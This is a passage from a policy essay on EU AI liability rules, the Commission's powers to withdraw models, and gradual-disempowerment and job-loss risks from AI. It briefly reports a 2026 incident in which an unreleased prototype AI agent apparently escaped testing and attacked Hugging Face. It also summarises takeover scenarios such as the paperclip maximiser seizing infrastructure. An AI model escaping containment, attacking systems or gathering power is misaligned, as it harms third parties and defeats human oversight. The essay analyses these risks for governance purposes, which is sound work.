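- The court also presumes a defect if the product malfunctioned obviously or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
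- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The one about safety rules links the EU's pre-sale rules to liability, because breaking a pre-sale rule makes a later lawsuit easier to win. Postponing the high-risk duties therefore also weakens liability, since victims will have fewer rules to cite until December 2027.

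These changes should help a person whose injury has one likely cause, but they do little for harm from a small increase in risk across many people. If a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, as in the earlier example, the chance that it caused any particular user's suicide would be about 1 in 100. No family could show from those figures alone that the chatbot was the likely cause.

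The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. They can't claim for financial loss without such harm, or for discrimination by itself. The invented lender's customers would get nothing, and neither would people in the position of Robodebt's victims unless the debt had made them ill. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because only individuals can.

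### Ten years, or 25

A victim has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, even if the victim started using it much later, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Substantially modifying the product restarts the clock on this final deadline.

The extra 15 years make a large difference. In the earlier example, an AI companion eventually causes depression in 1 percent of its users, after an average delay of ten years. Among people who start using it on release day, about 63 percent of cases would appear within ten years and 92 percent within 25. The rest would appear too late for anyone to sue. Even the longer limit would be too short for many asbestos cancers.

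The directive makes companies responsible for some problems that arise after sale. A developer that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a defect came from a later update, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. This suits slow failures because it gives the developer a reason to keep monitoring. But a company can usually avoid paying if scientific knowledge before it gave up control of the product could not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defence, but where it remains, it could protect developers from claims over new psychological harms that researchers take years to recognise.

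The directive doesn't let contracts or national law cap what an injured person can claim, so it has no equivalent of the American liability limit for nuclear accidents. Still, a developer can't pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe could leave victims without full compensation. Countries may set up funds for victims of bankrupt companies, preferably without using public money, but the directive doesn't require them to.

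### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It covered cases in which a victim accuses a company of carelessness. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, people could have demanded evidence about a high-risk system they suspected of harming them. Courts would also have presumed a link between a company's fault and the harmful output, but the victim would still have had to prove the fault.

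In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and the member countries. It said it would consider whether to propose something else.

Businesses, and people who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss, must therefore rely mostly on national law. Some national laws are generous, and EU rules on discrimination and personal data also help in certain cases. But rules of proof differ between countries, so if a faulty hiring system rejected people unfairly in all 27 member states, an applicant in one might get the evidence while an applicant in another could not. The withdrawn directive would have helped most with slow, scattered harm, where the company usually holds the evidence, and less with losses too small to be worth a lawsuit.

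### Should liability come first?

While the AI Act was still a draft, Kretschmer and colleagues argued that the EU should make liability its main tool. A general-purpose system has too many uses for anyone to list the possible harms and write a rule against each. Companies may also learn to satisfy the rules without making their systems safer. If companies must instead remedy harmful results, they have a reason to keep track of their data and learn how to correct their systems.

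The draft law gave Kretschmer and colleagues strong examples of rules that were hard to follow. It required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they considered incompatible with how machine learning works. The final Act requires this only to the best extent possible. Kretschmer and colleagues also doubted that human overseers could prevent much harm, because people react slowly and someone who checks a sample of a system's decisions will probably miss rare mistakes. This criticism is sound for abrupt failures, but it supports automatic halts at least as well as it supports liability.

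In their scheme, responsibility depends on the source of the problem and on whether the system keeps changing. For example, a car park might use AI to read number plates. If the country introduces a new plate design, the developer should have to update the system, but if a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park should bear the loss. If people manipulate the data of a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the business offering it should share responsibility. For continuously updated systems, both should have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer should not be able to pass that duty on by contract.

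This duty to correct is the part of the proposal most useful against slow failures. A duty to correct the system, not just one person's bill, could have ended Robodebt in 2017, although somebody would still have needed the power to enforce it against the welfare department.

The main objection is that liability works badly when harm is too scattered for victims to sue or too large for the company to pay, as Shavell's model predicts, and the new directive has both weaknesses. Kretschmer and colleagues partly accept the point about size, since they would still allow advance bans on systems whose risks resemble those of nuclear technology. But identifying those systems before they cause a disaster requires the kind of testing the Code of Practice describes. Their proposal is therefore most convincing for the large middle group of AI uses, where harm is visible, limited and correctable.

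### How quickly could the Commission withdraw a model?

Under the European Commission's online edition of *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although this is called a request, a company that refuses risks a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The AI Office may first discuss other remedies with the company and can make the company's promises binding.

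The fastest route is an urgent order under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no minimum waiting period for such an order, whereas a company must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings before it can be fined. An urgent order might therefore take days, which is quick enough for a failure that lasts weeks but far too slow for one that lasts minutes.

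The Commission could act faster if it were already monitoring the model. It can demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, and it can make the company stop logging what inspectors do. The regulation also provides for companies to share information in real time. An official with a live feed of a developer's alerts could learn of a problem long before a written report was due.

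So far, the response has been much slower than the law allows. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Ten days later, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August. By 26 August, it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

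In mid-October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still gathering information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. There was no ongoing emergency, however, because the attack had ended before the Commission had any power to act.

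A shortage of experts may also slow the Office. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 for carrying out the whole Act. The Office also can't enforce the rules until August 2027 against models that were on the market before August 2025.

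The Commission's strongest powers apply to what companies sell in Europe. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so there was nothing to withdraw from the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission could perhaps press a developer to make its tests safer by threatening to restrict its released models, but it would probably have to show first that the tests had broken the Act.

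## Harms that accumulate without a single failure

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, and a court can order a company to pay damages. Both need to identify a company and a specific fault, but some harms have neither. Suppose 10,000 firms each use AI for work they once gave to two trainees. No system has malfunctioned and no firm has broken the law, but 20,000 young people can't find a first job. Many such small changes could also weaken public institutions or people's shared knowledge.

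These harms are the slowest, so the simple rule would assign them to monitoring and liability. Liability fails almost completely because there is nobody to sue. Monitoring can show that something is changing but often not why, so a government has to decide beforehand how much evidence it needs to act.

### Two routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential catastrophes, which would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is an AI far more capable than people that is told to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more of them, and each gain makes it harder to stop. An accumulative catastrophe can result from many ordinary AI systems whose limited damage adds up.

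| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly through almost every part of society | Along particular links, such as those between the economy and politics, where disruptions reinforce each other |
| Collapse | The system's power grows until nobody can stop it | Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock brings it down |

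Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

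Slow damage can make a society more likely to collapse after a sudden attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack this serious has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one attack in 100, its chance of collapse over 20 years is about 0.4 percent. If a weakened society would fail to recover from 30 in 100, its chance is about 11 percent, even though attacks are no more common. Better automatic protection for power grids would reduce the danger in both cases, but it would not repair the damage that made the weakened society fragile.

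For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. A tiered system would connect the two, using existing agencies where possible. Specialists in bias or misinformation rarely work with specialists in catastrophe, so a risk that neither group covers can grow unnoticed.

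One objection is that nobody could track so many small effects or predict how they will combine. Kasirzadeh replies that acknowledging the complexity is an advantage, because it leads people to look for the connections that matter and build monitoring around them. She also recommends computer simulations of how the risks interact. Her argument is a good reason to try monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. She wants regulators to know when disruption is approaching a critical threshold, but she leaves it to later research to determine how to set thresholds and which early warning signs to trust.

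### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that can happen without a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of national income. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers who are willing to obey.

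If AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers, those reasons weaken. Competition makes the change hard to refuse, since a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. People as a whole could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against anyone and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem instead of solving it, because people would depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway has a great deal of oil money and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

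The usual economic statistics could look excellent while these harms accumulate. Suppose national income doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while the share paid to workers falls from 60 to 35 percent. Total wages still rise from $60 billion to $70 billion, so workers are better off on average even though they receive a much smaller share of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues would therefore measure influence as well as income. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still create and how common close relationships with AI have become. For politics, they would track the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They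 would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Finally, they would watch for influence crossing from one area to another, for example when AI is used in lobbying.

These measures would make the argument easier to test, but most have no obvious danger level. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

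*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. This is a serious gap, especially in Kasirzadeh's account, because a society with mass unemployment and failing institutions might not be able to keep building data centres. However, the resulting slowdown could come too late to prevent the damage.

### What employment data can show

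Young people's employment is one of the easiest of these gradual changes to measure, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month. Several research groups have looked for an effect of AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The largest reported effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. The study found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the relative decline at 16 percent after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

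A 19 percent gap doesn't show how many of these young people are out of work. If 1,000 young people have exposed jobs, 1,000 have other jobs, and 105 move from the first group to the second, the groups become 895 and 1,105. The first is then 19 percent smaller, although nobody has lost a job. At the other extreme, the gap would also be 19 percent if 190 people in the first group lost their jobs and found nothing else while employment in the second stayed the same.

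Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France by counting people as they entered and left jobs. Their October 2026 post for the Banque de France, *Generative AI*, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI heavily don't differ clearly from others in total employment. A firm of 1,000 people that used to hire 150 a year and lose 150 might now hire 110 and lose 110. Its headcount would stay the same even though it hired 40 fewer people a year.

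The Canadian evidence points the other way. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, though more slowly for younger workers. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less regardless of exposure, and that almost 90 percent of firms using AI report no change in headcount. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* describes a newer Statistics Canada study that found little evidence that AI caused the decline.

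| | People and data | Effect on young people | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22 to 25; payroll records to June 2026 | 19 percent gap between exposed and less exposed work | No widespread losses |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French people aged 21 to 29; permanent hires and departures since late 2022 | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations | No clear difference at firms that use AI heavily |
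| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian workers; employment from November 2022 to December 2025 | Slower growth for younger workers, for unclear reasons | Generally grew, whatever the exposure |

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal. This resembles the French result, but the Bank measured the change from 2019, so part of it may have come before ChatGPT.

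These studies are less contradictory than they look, because a country's total employment can grow while first jobs in certain occupations become harder to get. The main disagreement is over whether AI explains the difficulty. Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate AI's effect from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that it gives employers less reason to hire young people. But the 2025 Stanford version found much the same decline after excluding jobs that can be done remotely, which is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. The effects of AI and remote work are harder to separate in France. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers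 à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons, so asking employers would not settle whether AI caused particular job losses. It concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

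AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in the United States, where the gap is large, specific to young people and still widening. The case is weaker in France and weaker still in Canada. Even with unusually detailed payroll data, the Stanford researchers did not report the gap until August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Nobody has data that good for measuring a loss of trust in information.

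### Why people ignore slow warnings

The International Risk Governance Council has studied what it calls slow-developing catastrophic risks, in which gradual change seems manageable until a system crosses a threshold and shifts abruptly. Boin and colleagues, who study creeping crises, observe that smaller events usually foreshadow such a crisis, but that authorities still address it only partly.

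In a slow decline, there is no day when action is obviously necessary. Each warning has an innocent explanation, and people get used to the warnings, as staff at Davis-Besse did when they kept replacing clogged filters. Action immediately burdens people who are aware of the burden, such as employers facing a new tax. The benefits come years later, to people who may never learn that they were in danger. Some of those who profit from the trend will also resist efforts to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes.

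Comparing each year with the last makes a decline even easier to overlook. Suppose a country loses 5 percent of its local reporters every year. An alarm set to sound after a 10 percent fall in one year would never sound, although more than half the reporters would be gone after 14 years. If the alarm compared each year with a fixed starting year, it would sound in the third year. The price bands on American stock exchanges have the same weakness as the first alarm.

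### Whom to sue, what to license and when to act

A young person who doesn't get a job can't tell whether AI was the reason, and no single employer caused the shortage of jobs. Victims of the invented lender at least had a wrong bill and a company to blame. Even if every disappointed applicant sued, a court would probably find that the employers had done nothing wrong. Strict liability wouldn't help much, because each applicant would still have to show that a particular firm's decision caused their loss.

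A tax can work even when no single firm is to blame for the harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates, which could pay for redistribution and subsidise human work in important sectors. As with emissions that build up over decades, one more firm's use of AI does little extra damage, which favours putting a price on that use. But a government would have to decide how much of a bank's revenue comes from AI when the bank uses it in every department.

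Licensing individual models can also miss these harms. A model that drafts business letters could pass every test for dangerous abilities, because the harm comes from millions of people using it, which testers wouldn't see. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and in making sure people's needs are met.

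A licence could instead restrict particular uses. Kulveit and colleagues mention requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some fields and restricting its ownership of assets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since firms will look for ways around them and countries without them may grow faster. Stopgaps are still worthwhile where the loss would be hard to reverse; for example, a court system that stopped training judges for 20 years could not replace them in a year.

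Monitoring is the most useful of the four tools here, if it tracks the right things. Total employment figures would not have shown the French decline, so a labour ministry should count first jobs as well as all jobs, and compare both counts with those from a fixed year. It should also have its own access to payroll data, since a private company that supplies records to researchers could stop supplying them.

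An automatic halt makes little sense for AI as a whole. If a government switched off AI across the economy because youth hiring had fallen, and trade tensions turned out to be the cause, it would have created an enormous false halt. But a threshold can trigger other responses. A government could commit to subsidising first jobs if the gap between exposed and less exposed work stayed above 20 percent for a year, and to holding a public inquiry if the gap spread to workers in their thirties. These thresholds would be political choices, but setting them in advance would make it harder for a government to explain away the next bad result.

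The present evidence is strong enough to justify a job subsidy but not restrictions on AI. A subsidy helps young people whether hiring fell because of AI, remote work or a weak economy, whereas restrictions help only if AI is the cause. If France paid employers €5,000 for each young person they hired, and this restored the 75,000 missing contracts on top of 300,000 that employers would have offered anyway, each additional job would cost €25,000. The government could begin in half the country's regions, chosen at random, compare them with the rest, and end the payments if hiring didn't improve within two years.
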